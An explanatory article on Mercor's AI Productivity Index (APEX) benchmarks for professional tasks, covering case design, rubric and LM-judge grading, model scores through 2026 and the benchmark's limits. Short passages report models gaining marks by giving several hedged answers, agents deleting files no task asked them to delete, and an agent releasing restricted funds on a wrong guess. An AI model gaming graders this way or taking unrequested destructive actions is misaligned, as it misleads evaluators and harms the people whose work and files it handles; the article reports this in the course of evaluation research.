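# Mercor's AI Productivity Index (APEX): how it was built, what models scored and how it was received

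## What APEX tests and how it was built

The AI Productivity Index (APEX) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, for language models like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The San Francisco company Mercor released the first version, APEX-v1.0, in autumn 2025. It has 200 cases drawn from four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm, and primary care physician. Each case has a prompt that describes a piece of work, such as a legal memo or a company valuation, and source documents that supply the facts. It also has a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer contains, written by a professional in the field. The model being tested reads the prompt and documents and replies in text, and other language models grade the reply against the rubric.

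Mercor recruits professionals as contractors and sells their work to companies that build AI. A contractor might write tasks, grade a model's answers or rate the videos it generates. In *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, Riley (2026) reported that most of this work so far had gone to the leading AI laboratories, and that annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June 2026. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), put the number of experts in its network at more than five million. Presumably far fewer get work in a given year, since a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Mercor also licenses ready-made training data.

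*The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, argued that few tests outside coding measured abilities with economic value. Well-known benchmarks of the time used academic questions, such as GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Coding was the exception partly because it is easier to mark. Automated tests can check a program, but no such test exists for a merger memo. In the launch post, *Introducing APEX*, Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025) said that better than a pocketful of PhDs would be "a model that can reliably do your taxes".

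OpenAI had tried to fill that gap a few days before APEX launched with GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. A year later, Mercor still considered most of the gap open. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks against the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and found that only 208 had at least one task with five or more test prompts. That count is surely too low, because Mercor picked the 29 itself, left out benchmarks that the best models had already mastered, and capped the number for each family of jobs. Mercor acknowledges the downward bias and calls the results provisional. It also sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the gap looking wide, but a longer list of benchmarks would probably show the same broad pattern, with plenty of tests for programmers and lawyers and almost none for court clerks.

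### Recruiting the experts

Mercor recruited contributors through its own hiring platform, looking for backgrounds such as three or more years at a top consulting firm and favouring people who had labelled data before. Candidates were interviewed for 30 to 45 minutes on their knowledge of their field, their reasoning and communication, and their understanding of what AI might do in their industry. Those who did well took a paid assessment, lasting one to two hours, of whether they could write prompts and rubrics. Mercor gave contracts to the people who passed, kept checking on them during the project, and dismissed those who underperformed.

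Seventy-six experts, with an average of 7.25 years' experience, contributed at least one case. The launch post put the team at about 100, which may include people who had no case accepted. The table gives the figures Fennelly and colleagues reported for each job. A token is the unit in which language models process text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one.

| Job | Experts | Mean experience (years) | Cases | Criteria per case | Source documents per case | Tokens in the sources per case |
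|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 20 | 8.7 | 50 | 20.3 | 4.6 | 15,787 |
| Management consulting | 18 | 6.9 | 50 | 32.1 | 5.2 | 18,445 |
| Law | 20 | 5.0 | 50 | 27.7 | 7.0 | 31,029 |
| Medicine | 18 | 8.8 | 50 | 36.2 | 6.5 | 41,443 |

The experts came from a narrow, prestigious part of each profession. The bankers had worked at firms including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, the consultants at McKinsey, BCG and Bain, the lawyers at Latham & Watkins and Skadden, and the physicians at hospitals such as Mount Sinai. Their rubrics therefore roughly reflect what a senior person at an elite American institution would expect from a junior one, which might differ from what a small-town solicitor or a rural clinic would want.

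Eleven of the paper's fourteen authors work at Mercor, and the other three are outside advisers. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index*, the benchmark's web page, Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School advised on law, Dominic Barton, a former head of McKinsey, on consulting, and the cardiologist Eric Topol on medicine. The page lists no adviser for investment banking. The three advised on the design and scope of the tasks in their own fields. Fortune (2025) wrote that the advisers each helped design rubrics and the structure of cases as well, and it counted the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers among them. Summers is not an author of the paper, but its acknowledgements thank him and many others for feedback and help.

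### Writing the cases

Each expert began by listing their three to five most common tasks at work and the seniority each requires. Mercor used these answers to estimate how people in each profession divide their time. Bankers, for example, spend an estimated 30% of their time on financial modelling and valuation, 25% on writing pitch material for clients and 20% on researching industries and companies.

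Foody and colleagues wrote that the prompts match those shares exactly, so that 30% of the banking cases are modelling and valuation. The paper says only that the estimates guided the choice of prompts, which seems the safer claim. Corporate lawyers reported spending 30% of their time drafting and negotiating contracts, yet the paper lists contract redlining (marking up changes to a draft) among the tasks with little coverage. The medical cases lean towards patients arriving at an emergency department, which is an odd emphasis for a test of primary care.

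Every prompt asks for something a professional would deliver, such as a diagnosis or a research memo. The experts estimated that each case would take a peer between one and eight hours, with an average of 3.5. The prompts are mostly short, averaging 430 tokens, although the longest is 2,806.

The experts then found source documents for each prompt, or created them where none were freely available, as with patient records. A case could include PDFs and spreadsheet-style data files totaling up to 100,000 tokens. Mercor set this limit so that the documents would fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every model it planned to test. Cases average about 27,000 tokens across six documents. Mercor converted all the files to plain text with the same software and attached the text to the prompt, so every model received the same text and none had to search for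 the right document.

Most of the expertise went into the rubric, which breaks the quality of an answer into criteria. Each criterion is a self-contained statement about the answer that is either true or false. Fennelly and colleagues compare criteria to the small automated tests that programmers write for pieces of code. Rubrics in APEX-v1.0 have between 7 and 54 criteria, with an average of 29 and a total of 5,818.

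In one of the paper's sample cases, the client is the widower and sole heir of a musician who recorded three albums under a 1988 contract. The contract describes the recordings as "works made for hire", a legal category that would make the record company their author. The client wants to know whether he owns the copyrights and, if not, whether he can get them back. The model has to answer in a memo of at most 1,500 words, with citations, using only the attached sources. The prompt also specifies the answers to several side issues, including that the musician counted as an independent contractor.

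The rubric for this case has 22 criteria. Some require the answer to say that the client does not own the copyrights now but can terminate the transfer between January 2024 and the end of 2028. Others concern form, and the first two require only that the answer look like a legal memorandum and stay within the word limit. All 22 carry the same weight, so a model earns as much for formatting its answer as a memo as for telling the client that he doesn't own the copyrights.

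Equal weights also mean that one early error can remove much of a model's score in cases that consist of a long calculation. A sample consulting case asks for a forecast of world demand for PET plastic bottles from 2024 to 2030, and its rubric has 32 criteria, nearly all of them single numbers. One is the annual growth rate of the world population, 0.90%. Seven population forecasts depend on that rate, seven bottle counts depend on the forecasts, and seven tonnages depend on the counts. A model that got the growth rate slightly wrong and did everything else correctly would fail 22 of the 32 criteria and score 31%. In the copyright case, a similar slip might make it fail only one criterion. An APEX score therefore depends on how an expert divided up the work as well as how much of it the model got right.

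Review had two stages. A contributor first submitted the prompt alone, and a reviewer could approve it, ask for changes or reject it. The contributor wrote the rubric only after the prompt was approved, and the rubric was then reviewed too. The reviewers were contributors whom Mercor had promoted for exceptional work. Software that used language models also gave the writers instant feedback. Medicine was the hardest field, with the most disagreement between writers and reviewers.

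Contributors started 300 prompts and reviewers accepted 200. That suggests real selection, though the totals don't show how many of the other 100 failed review and how many their writers abandoned.

Mercor said the 200 cases cost more than $500,000 to develop, or over $2,500 each. At the average rate it advertised to contractors at the time, $81 an hour, $2,500 would pay for about 30 hours of work. This estimate is rough, since some of the money must have gone to reviewers, rejected prompts and other overheads. Even so, writing a test of a professional task seems to have cost several times more than having a professional do the task once.

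Mercor paid for the cases in APEX-v1.0 and kept them private as a held-out set, so AI companies cannot see them or train their models on them. The sample cases in the paper come from the same experts but are not part of the set.

### From criteria to a score

APEX-v1.0 tested 23 models three times on every case. At 29 criteria per answer, that comes to more than 400,000 individual marks, so Mercor used language models as judges instead of human experts. The three LM judges were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 4. All three worked from the same short instruction, which included one criterion and the full answer. Each judge had to return a 1 if the answer fully satisfied the criterion and a 0 if not, with an explanation of two or three sentences.

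The instruction to the judges did not include the source documents. A judge could check that a memo gave the end of 2028 as the deadline, because the criterion stated the date, but it could not look up whether other claims in the memo were true. The rubrics also had no criteria that deducted marks for errors. In a check on one model's answers, the judges' marks matched those of human experts on 89% of criteria.

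The marks became a score in four steps:

1. For each criterion, the majority of the three judges decided. Two passes and a fail made a pass.
2. The score for an answer was the percentage of its criteria that passed, so 16 out of 20 gave 80%.
3. Each model answered every prompt three times, and the median of the three scores counted. Scores of 60%, 70% and 85% would go down as 70%.
4. The average of these results over all 200 cases gave the model's place on the leaderboard.

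The repeat attempts mattered because models rarely give the same answer twice. On average, the best and worst of a model's three scores on a prompt were 11.9 percentage points apart. Fennelly and colleagues decided against counting the best attempt because one lucky answer could hide a generally weak performance. Mercor later simplified the grading and increased the number of attempts per case to eight, as *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) announced in December 2025.

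The average from the last step is the mean score, the figure that Mercor uses to rank models on this benchmark. It gives credit for incomplete answers, and a published case, Task 1588, shows how much that can matter. The task is to work through a buyout model, a financial forecast of what an investor would earn by purchasing a company. Its rubric has ten criteria, all of them numbers, with a tolerance of about 1% on each. (The paper's sample banking case uses similar margins. It values the diabetes business of the device maker Medtronic at $26,566 million, and any answer between roughly $26,300 million and $26,832 million passes.)

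A model that got all five figures right for the first scenario in Task 1588 but only two for the second would meet seven of the ten criteria and score 70%. An investor who needed to compare the two scenarios would still have to find out which figures were wrong and redo the second scenario before using the result.

A stricter measure, Pass@1, treats that answer as a failure. Mercor defines it as the percentage of tasks that a model completes on a single attempt, meeting every criterion in the rubric. A model that scored exactly 70% on every case would have a mean score of 70% and a Pass@1 of zero. Another model that answered 70 cases out of 100 perfectly and failed every criterion in the other 30 would score 70% on both measures. The two models have the same mean score, but an employer would find the second far more useful, at least if there were some way of knowing which answers to trust.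 Mercor's next benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), in which models work through longer tasks with files and office software, used Pass@1 for its leaderboard.

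## What models scored, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5 came first on APEX-v1.0, with a mean score of 64.2%. xAI's Grok 4 scored 61.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.4%. Another five of the 23 models scored between 59% and just over 60%, so the order just behind GPT-5 means little. The weaker models were further apart, and Microsoft's Phi 4 Multimodal came last with 20.7%.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 35.9%. GPT-5, released fifteen months later, scored 28 points higher on the same cases with the same grading. Most of that gain had already come with OpenAI's o3, which was released in spring 2025 and scored 59.9%.

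GPT-5 led in all four jobs, according to Mercor, with 70.5% in law, 64.8% in consulting, 62.0% in medicine and 59.7% in banking. Nearly all of its credit came from incomplete answers. It earned full marks on only two of the 200 cases, one in law and one in banking, which would be a Pass@1 of about 1%. Mercor described both cases as mostly basic reasoning, simple calculations and looking things up. Long rubrics make full marks hard to get, but GPT-5's rate is still far below the 56% expected of a model with a 98% chance of passing each of 29 criteria independently.

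Foody and colleagues concluded that no model met the "production bar" for automating work in any of the four professions, and that all would need substantial human oversight. GPT-5 had scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, so there was still a wide gap between how models performed on exam questions and on professional tasks.

More expensive models did not reliably score higher. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored slightly below the cheaper Sonnet 4. OpenAI's o3 Pro beat o3 by 0.1 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.3. These differences are too small to show that the cheaper models were better, but they do show that the expensive ones added very little on these cases.

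Scores seem to have depended more on the case than on the model. Differences between models explained only 22.8% of the variation in scores. Nearly every model scored above 90% on a few cases and below 5% on a few others. A different selection of cases could therefore produce quite different scores, as happened in Mercor's next version.

### The expanded version

In December 2025 Mercor released APEX-v1-extended, which doubled the held-out set to 400 cases, and tested ten models on it. GPT-5 came first again, with 67.0%. The same model had scored 2.8 points lower on the earlier version, but much of the test had changed, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

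Mercor had added 50 cases for each job. It had also cut the average rubric from 29 criteria to 15, partly by writing shorter rubrics for the new cases and partly by removing criteria from the old ones. A single language model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, replaced the panel of three, and a model's result on a case became the mean of eight attempts instead of the median of three.

Foody and colleagues wrote that the cases had become more complex, which is hard to reconcile with Mercor's other figures. The average number of source documents fell from 5.8 to 3.7, and the experts' estimate of how long a case would take a professional fell from 3.5 hours to 2.7.

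Six models took both versions:

| Model | APEX-v1.0 | APEX-v1-extended | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.2% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 61.3% | 63.5% | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 57.3% | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 59.4% | −0.7 |
| o3 | 59.9% | 63.5% | +3.6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 55.3% | 51.4% | −3.9 |

The score changes average out to almost zero, so the extended version was about as hard overall, but it suited some models better than others. o3 scored half a point below Gemini 2.5 Flash on APEX-v1.0 and six points above it on the extended version. Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat Flash on the extended version, reversing an earlier surprise in which the cheaper Flash had scored higher.

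Mercor changed everything at once, so readers can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed. Using different cases could alone have changed the scores. Mercor also published 100 cases from the same writers and ran the same ten models on them, with the same judge and again with eight attempts. GPT-5 scored 65.7% on the published cases, close to its result on the held-out set, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 45.4%, down from 57.3% on the held-out set.

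Comparisons within the extended version are safer. Scores differed by more than chance would explain in 35 of the 45 pairs of models. Gemini 3 Pro, then a new release, scored 64.3%, about five points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 scored 63.1%, nearly twelve points above Opus 4.1.

GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5, at 59.4% against 67.0%. Foody and colleagues found this unsurprising, since OpenAI had meant GPT-5.1 mainly to be more conversational. That explanation seems incomplete, because GPT-5.1 almost matched GPT-5 in law and medicine but was 11 points behind in consulting and 17 behind in banking. Those two jobs involve the most calculation, so GPT-5.1 probably had trouble with numbers or spreadsheets.

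### APEX-Agents

The first two versions gave the model every relevant document. In APEX-Agents, which Mercor launched in January 2026, the model has to find the documents itself and take many steps to complete a task. The benchmark has 480 tasks, with 160 each from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and none from medicine.

Each task takes place inside one of 33 simulated projects, which Vidgen and colleagues call worlds. To make each world, a group of professionals took roles such as partner and associate and spent five to ten days on an invented assignment, while another expert played the customer. In one world, consultants at a fictional firm plan a wellness company's international expansion. Each team's emails, research and slide decks became its world's files, which number 166 on average. The agent can't search the web, but it has nine applications: calendar,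 chat, mail, documents, spreadsheets, presentations, PDFs, a file system and a tool for running code.

One short task is to find the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company. The agent has to take the share price from a valuation model and the earnings per share from the annual financials, then reply with one number to two decimal places. Most tasks require only a message like this, but 58 of the 480 require a new or edited file. Experts estimated that a task would take a professional 1.8 hours on average. When other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch, they took about 1.4 hours per task.

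The rubrics have four criteria on average, because they cover only what an answer must contain. Ninety-two tasks have a single criterion, so an agent can do most of the work on one of them correctly and still score zero.

Each of eight agents attempted every task eight times. The last two columns give the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded at least once and the share on which it succeeded all eight times.

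| Model | Pass@1 | Mean score | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 39.5% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 38.7% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.8% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 34.1% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 30.3% | 32.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
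| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

The top two models' scores are too close to separate statistically. Surprisingly, Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model in the same family. This may be partly because Flash used about eight times as many tokens per attempt. Another reason may be how Mercor made the tasks. The writers could test drafts on GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then revise them, presumably to make them harder. Those three models all scored 18.3% or 18.4%, behind two models that were not available for testing drafts. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and might have beaten it anyway, but if writers adjusted tasks to defeat Gemini 3 Pro, that could easily have made Flash look better by comparison.

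Gemini 3 Flash was also the LM judge, so it graded its own answers. Vidgen and colleagues compared its grades with those of human experts and found that it had wrongly passed one of the 84 criteria checked for its own answers. That was similar to its error rate on other models' answers, although 84 is a small sample.

Repeated attempts showed how uneven the agents were. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 36.7% of the tasks, and all eight times on 13.4%. It failed all eight attempts on 63% of the tasks, and its success varied from one attempt to the next on the remaining 23%. If it had had the same 24% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded at least once on 89% of them and all eight times on practically none.

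The agents' order changed slightly as the number of required successes rose. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 had the same Pass@1, but Opus succeeded eight times out of eight on 8.8% of tasks and Gemini on only 6.5%, which puts Gemini behind GPT-5 as well. Vidgen and colleagues nevertheless reported that the order stayed the same, which they said suggested that the agents differed little in consistency.

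Agents had much lower mean scores here than models had on APEX-v1-extended, even though the mean is the more generous measure. GPT-5 averaged 32.9%, compared with 67.0% a month earlier. Much of the drop is probably because agents had to search through files and operate software, but a rubric confined to essentials also offers fewer easy marks.

### Scores in late 2026

Mercor now calls the extended version APEX-1. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon as having the best overall mean score on it, 81.1%. The leaderboard still describes a held-out set of 400 cases, 100 for each job, so its scores can reasonably be compared with those from December 2025, provided that Mercor has not changed the LM judge or the rubrics since. The table gives the best score by any model in each job.

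| Job | December 2025 | November 2026 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management consulting | 64.0% | 87.0% | 23.0 |
| Investment banking | 63.0% | 83.6% | 20.6 |
| Law | 77.9% | 79.7% | 1.8 |
| Medicine | 65.5% | 76.8% | 11.3 |

Law had been the easiest of the four jobs by more than 12 points, and its scores have hardly moved. Models may have improved most at calculation, which matters more in banking and consulting. Law scores may also be close to a ceiling, if lawyers would dispute some of the criteria or the judge fails some good answers. Either way, models still can't finish many legal tasks. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of 1,749 legal tasks from the legal software company Harvey, Mercor ranks Gemini 4 Argon first, with a Pass@1 of 27.4%.

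The rankings by job don't seem to cover the same models as the overall ranking. On Mercor's leaderboard, Gemini 4 Neon is first in medicine, joint second in consulting and third in banking, but it is missing from the overall top five. To fall outside the top five, it would need to score about 60% or less in law, well below GPT-5's law score in 2025.

Mercor also gives two different figures for how many times each model attempts a case, with eight on the leaderboard page and four in its *Benchmarking methodology*. The difference hardly affects the ranking. In December 2025 a model's repeated scores on one case had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Averaging over 400 cases reduces the random error to roughly 0.16 points with eight attempts and 0.23 with four. Mercor's published margins of error for the leading models are about 2 points, nearly all of which must come from the limited number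 of cases.

The newest APEX-Agents scores are harder to interpret. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 84.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 80.1%. Mercor calls mean score the leaderboard's primary metric on the benchmark's web page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. If the November figures are mean scores, the comparable January figure is 39.5%.

These scores are almost certainly Pass@1. An October chart in Mercor's *APEX newsletter* gave the same 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon and labelled it Pass@1. The chart also gave Fable 5.1 68.6%, the same Pass@1 score that *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) had reported in September.

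The metric is therefore the same as in January, but the test is not, because in September Mercor moved to a revised set of 240 tasks with a new judge, which raised scores overall. The leading scores, all Pass@1, line up as follows:

| Month in 2026 | Leading model | Pass@1 | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | Original, 480 tasks |
| June | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% | Original, 480 tasks |
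| September | Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 1.1, 240 tasks |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% | 1.1, 240 tasks |

The June score, from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), is the best comparison for 24.0%. The leading Pass@1 on the original tasks doubled in about five months. Fable 5, in second place with 45.0%, solved 246 of the 480 tasks (51%) at least once in four attempts, more than any model had solved with eight attempts in January.

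Some of this rise may be spurious. In July Mercor discovered that models were gaining marks by giving several answers to the same question, so it removed or withheld some scores. This would explain why Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* calls Anthropic's Opus 5 the "new leader" with 43.5%, six points below the June record.

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, provides some outside support for the June figure. It measured Gemini 3.5 Flash at 47.1% in its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, an implementation of Mercor's test. That is within Mercor's margin of error of 3.9 points. Qwen4 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leads that benchmark with 59.1%.

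The rise from 68.6% to 84.2% on version 1.1 took about ten weeks. Better models are the obvious explanation, though training on data like Mercor's may have contributed. By job, the best scores in November were 95.3% in consulting, 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law, again the lowest of the three.

Consistency has improved too. Bennett and colleagues report that in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four attempts on 56.3% of the tasks, the highest share of any model. The best result in January was 13.4%, but that test required eight successes per task instead of four and used the original tasks.

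## How far the scores measure professional work

### The accuracy of the grading

APEX scores mean little unless the LM judges mark answers roughly as a professional would. Mercor reports that on APEX-v1.0, the panel of three judges agreed with human graders on 89% of criteria (84.3% in law and 94.5% in consulting). At that rate, the judges and humans would differ on about three of the 29 criteria in a typical rubric. The gap between law and consulting makes sense because many consulting criteria are single numbers, while a legal criterion may depend on whether a vague paragraph reaches the required conclusion.

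Some of the differences were probably human mistakes, because nobody reviewed the human grades. Experts also disagree with one another. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark the same 1,687 criteria for *APEX-Accounting*, a later benchmark of bookkeeping tasks. Pairs of experts agreed on an average of 92.8% of the criteria, so 89% may not be far below the rate at which two professionals would agree.

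A more serious problem is that the v1.0 check covered only one model's answers, so it can't show whether the judges were more lenient with some models than with others. Benchek and colleagues compared their own judge, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with the experts' majority verdict on 40 answers from each of three models. About 8% of the passes it gave to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were wrong, against 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for Fable 5. After subtracting the passes it wrongly withheld, the judge still gave GPT-5.6 Sol about 5% too many, which raised its score on that benchmark by two or three points. Benchek and colleagues see no inflation for any particular model in these figures. That reading seems too generous to the judge, though 40 answers per model is a small sample.

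Judge errors matter most when a model needs full marks. GPT-5 got full marks on two of the 200 cases in APEX-v1.0. If the judges wrongly failed 5% of criteria, a flawless answer to a 29-criterion case would get full marks less than a quarter of the time. A few of GPT-5's near misses may therefore have been complete answers.

The three judges were also among the 23 models on the leaderboard, so they might have favoured their own answers. Majority voting limited the effect of any bias, since a biased judge could change a mark only when the other two disagreed. That safeguard ended in December 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most lenient of the three, became the only judge. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers much, since its score fell slightly on the extended version while o3's rose. The cases had also changed, so this is only a rough check.

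Benchek and colleagues tested for self-preference more directly by entering their judge in the benchmark and having it grade its own answers. It scored 37.1%, level with the seventh of the nine ranked models, and they argue that a judge with a strong bias would have given itself a higher score. But nobody knows what score it deserved, and having a second judge grade the same answers would have settled the matter.

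The judge for APEX-Agents did much better than the v1.0 panel. Vidgen and colleagues reported 98.5% accuracy on 747 marks, with experts independently grading answers from three models. The improvement is probably real, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. APEX-Agents criteria cover only essentials, and its judge is given the task prompt and a log of the agent's changes, which the v1.0 judges were not. The judge wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that answers had met, so at four criteria per task it would reject about 7% of correct answers.

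### What the rubrics miss

An answer to an APEX-v1.0 case can gain marks but never lose them. False claims, irrelevant material and length don't lower the score unless a criterion forbids them. For example, one of the copyright memo's 22 criteria is a 1,500-word limit.

A sample medical case shows why longer answers might score higher. A six-year-old boy keeps wheezing and has been in hospital three times with lung infections. The prompt asks which tests to order, what the likely diagnosis is and how to treat him. Naming the diagnosis, an immune disorder called common variable immunodeficiency, meets one of the 35 criteria. Others require the usual dose of an asthma drug, a statement that his parents will need to be taught to inject it, and the disorder's most common non-infectious complication. A doctor who answered the questions correctly in a short paragraph would fail most of the criteria,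 while a model that included all the information it had about the disorder would score fairly well.

Mercor worried that longer answers might earn higher scores, and noticed that two high-scoring models, Qwen 3 235B and DeepSeek R1, gave repetitive and sometimes off-topic answers. It then fitted a straight line to scores and answer lengths, found that length explained only 2% of the variation in scores, and concluded that the problem was not substantial.

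That test is weak because a straight line assumes that every extra thousand characters has the same effect. The benefit of length, if there is one, should come early and then run out. Going from one page to five might add many marks, but going from 100 pages to 200 would add none. The longest answer ran to 821,912 characters, about the length of a substantial book, and a few enormous answers can flatten the line and hide any early gain.

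Difficulty could also hide an effect of answer length on scores, if hard cases draw long answers and low scores. Benchek and colleagues found a similar pattern on accounting tasks. Models scored higher when they were allowed to process more text, but under any one limit, they tended to score lower on the tasks where they processed more. Comparing long and short answers to the same case would avoid both problems.

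A related weakness is that a criterion checks only whether the right answer is present, so the models that gave several answers to one APEX-Agents question often passed. A banker who couldn't choose between the median and the mean might also pass by submitting two valuations, but a client would not be satisfied with that.

APEX-Agents 1.1, released in September 2026, no longer rewards hedging. Bennett and colleagues describe three changes. Experts audited the tasks and added information to the files so that each question had one defensible answer. A new judge gives zero for any criterion on which the model hedges, and the instructions to models now state this penalty. Compared with an ordinary judge, the new one cut some older models' Pass@1 by more than 20% but did not lower the scores of most of the newest models. The announcement covers only APEX-Agents, so hedging may still raise scores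 on APEX-1.

The stricter judge makes more mistakes of another kind, wrongly failing 8.0% of the criteria that answers meet, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary judge. If those errors were spread evenly and tasks still had about four criteria each, a perfect model would score only about 72% on Pass@1. Gemini 4 Carbon has since scored 84.2%, so either the errors are concentrated in a few answers or the sample Mercor used to test the judge was unusually hard to grade.

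The scores also don't reflect damage an agent does while working on a task. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs behind the January results, although no task called for it. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of those runs. The rubrics cover only what the user requested, so an agent could presumably delete a client's file and still pass.

### The distance from real work

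An APEX-v1.0 case is also easier than the work it represents. Mercor acknowledges that scores would be lower if models had to find the source documents themselves. Models reply in plain text, so the benchmark can't test whether they can build a working spreadsheet or a presentable slide deck.

The prompts also spell out much of the method. In the sample case on plastic bottles, the prompt specifies the file to use for each figure, the order of the calculations and how to round most of the results. The prompt for the buyout case, Task 1588, includes step-by-step instructions for dividing the profits. Rubrics need this precision, because a criterion that demands one exact number is unfair if there are several reasonable ways to calculate it. Matt Seck, a Mercor contractor, said in an interview that writing such prompts is more tedious than doing the task. A manager with a vague problem would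 have to define it this precisely before a model could reach its APEX score.

Coverage is uneven within each job. Besides the "primary care" cases that belong in an emergency department, Mercor reports having few banking cases on debt or restructuring, and particular gaps where a task needs non-public data. The consulting cases focus more on strategy than on helping a client carry it out. Other parts of these jobs don't fit the format at all. For example, physicians told Mercor that they spend about 20% of their time interviewing and examining patients and 15% on procedures.

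For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who estimated that core professional activities took up 47% of their working time. The rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. A model that did every core task perfectly would therefore cover less than half of their work week, although it would presumably also make some meetings unnecessary.

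APEX-Agents comes closer to professional work by making agents search for files and use software, but it still gives them no colleague to ask. When building APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues removed 24 candidate tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for more information. They acknowledge that this leaves out a skill staff accountants use constantly. A wrong guess can be expensive. In one of their tasks, Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 in restricted funds.

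A score also doesn't translate directly into value. Mercor warns that an answer scoring 60% might be "effectively useless", because many kinds of work are worth little until they are complete. It adds that a fairly weak model can still be useful inside a good product, such as one that makes the limits of the model's knowledge clear. A mean score of 81% on APEX-1 therefore doesn't mean a model can do 81% of a consultant's job or save 81% of their time.

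### Comparisons with people

A score of 64% would mean something very different if human professionals averaged 50% than if they averaged 95%. In the abstract of its v1.0 paper, Mercor claims a large gap between the best models and human experts, but the paper contains no human scores or other evidence for this claim. The claim may well have been true in 2025, though the medical rubric suggests that many competent professionals would score well below 100%.

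Experts did 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks from scratch and found minor faults in 10% of them, and Vidgen and colleagues then made similar corrections throughout the benchmark. The experts took an average of 1.37 hours per task, compared with an estimate of 1.70. The paper reports an overestimate of 33%, but that compares 1.37 with 1.82, the average estimate for all 480 tasks. For the 96 tasks in the study, the overestimate was 24%. If experts overestimated the APEX-v1.0 cases by the same proportion, the average case would take 2.8 hours, not 3.5. The paper doesn't report a human Pass@1 for the study, which would have been more useful than the times.

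Mercor did not publish human scores until October 2026. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, its researcher Aden Barton (2026) asked 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of four APEX-Accounting tasks. Each task involved finding the right numbers in a company's files, calculating the results and putting them in a table. The accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most human attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

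Opus 5 also cost much less than the accountants, at $0.21 for each criterion met compared with $10.35. The accountants' figure is based on the median wage of US accountants. These figures don't appear to include the cost of having someone check the model's work.

The label "junior" is slightly misleading, because all 12 were licensed accountants with about five and a half years' experience on average, more than the lawyers who wrote the cases for APEX-v1.0 had. Their scores were low in large part because the task writers had designed the tasks to make models fail. The tasks had realistic but easily missed requirements that built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin a result. The writers expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants also had no colleagues to consult and no prior knowledge of the company. Barton says the results don't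 mean accountants can be replaced, because the tasks tested what models do best and left out work such as talking to clients.

Barton goes further, suggesting that benchmark tasks are moving beyond what one person could do without a lot of time and help. But in an earlier check on the same benchmark, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of the full, unsimplified tasks to independent experts who had never seen them, with only the prompt and the files. The experts' answers matched the official ones on 273 of 276 criteria, or almost 99%. The best model at the time, Fable 5, averaged 56.4% on the whole benchmark.

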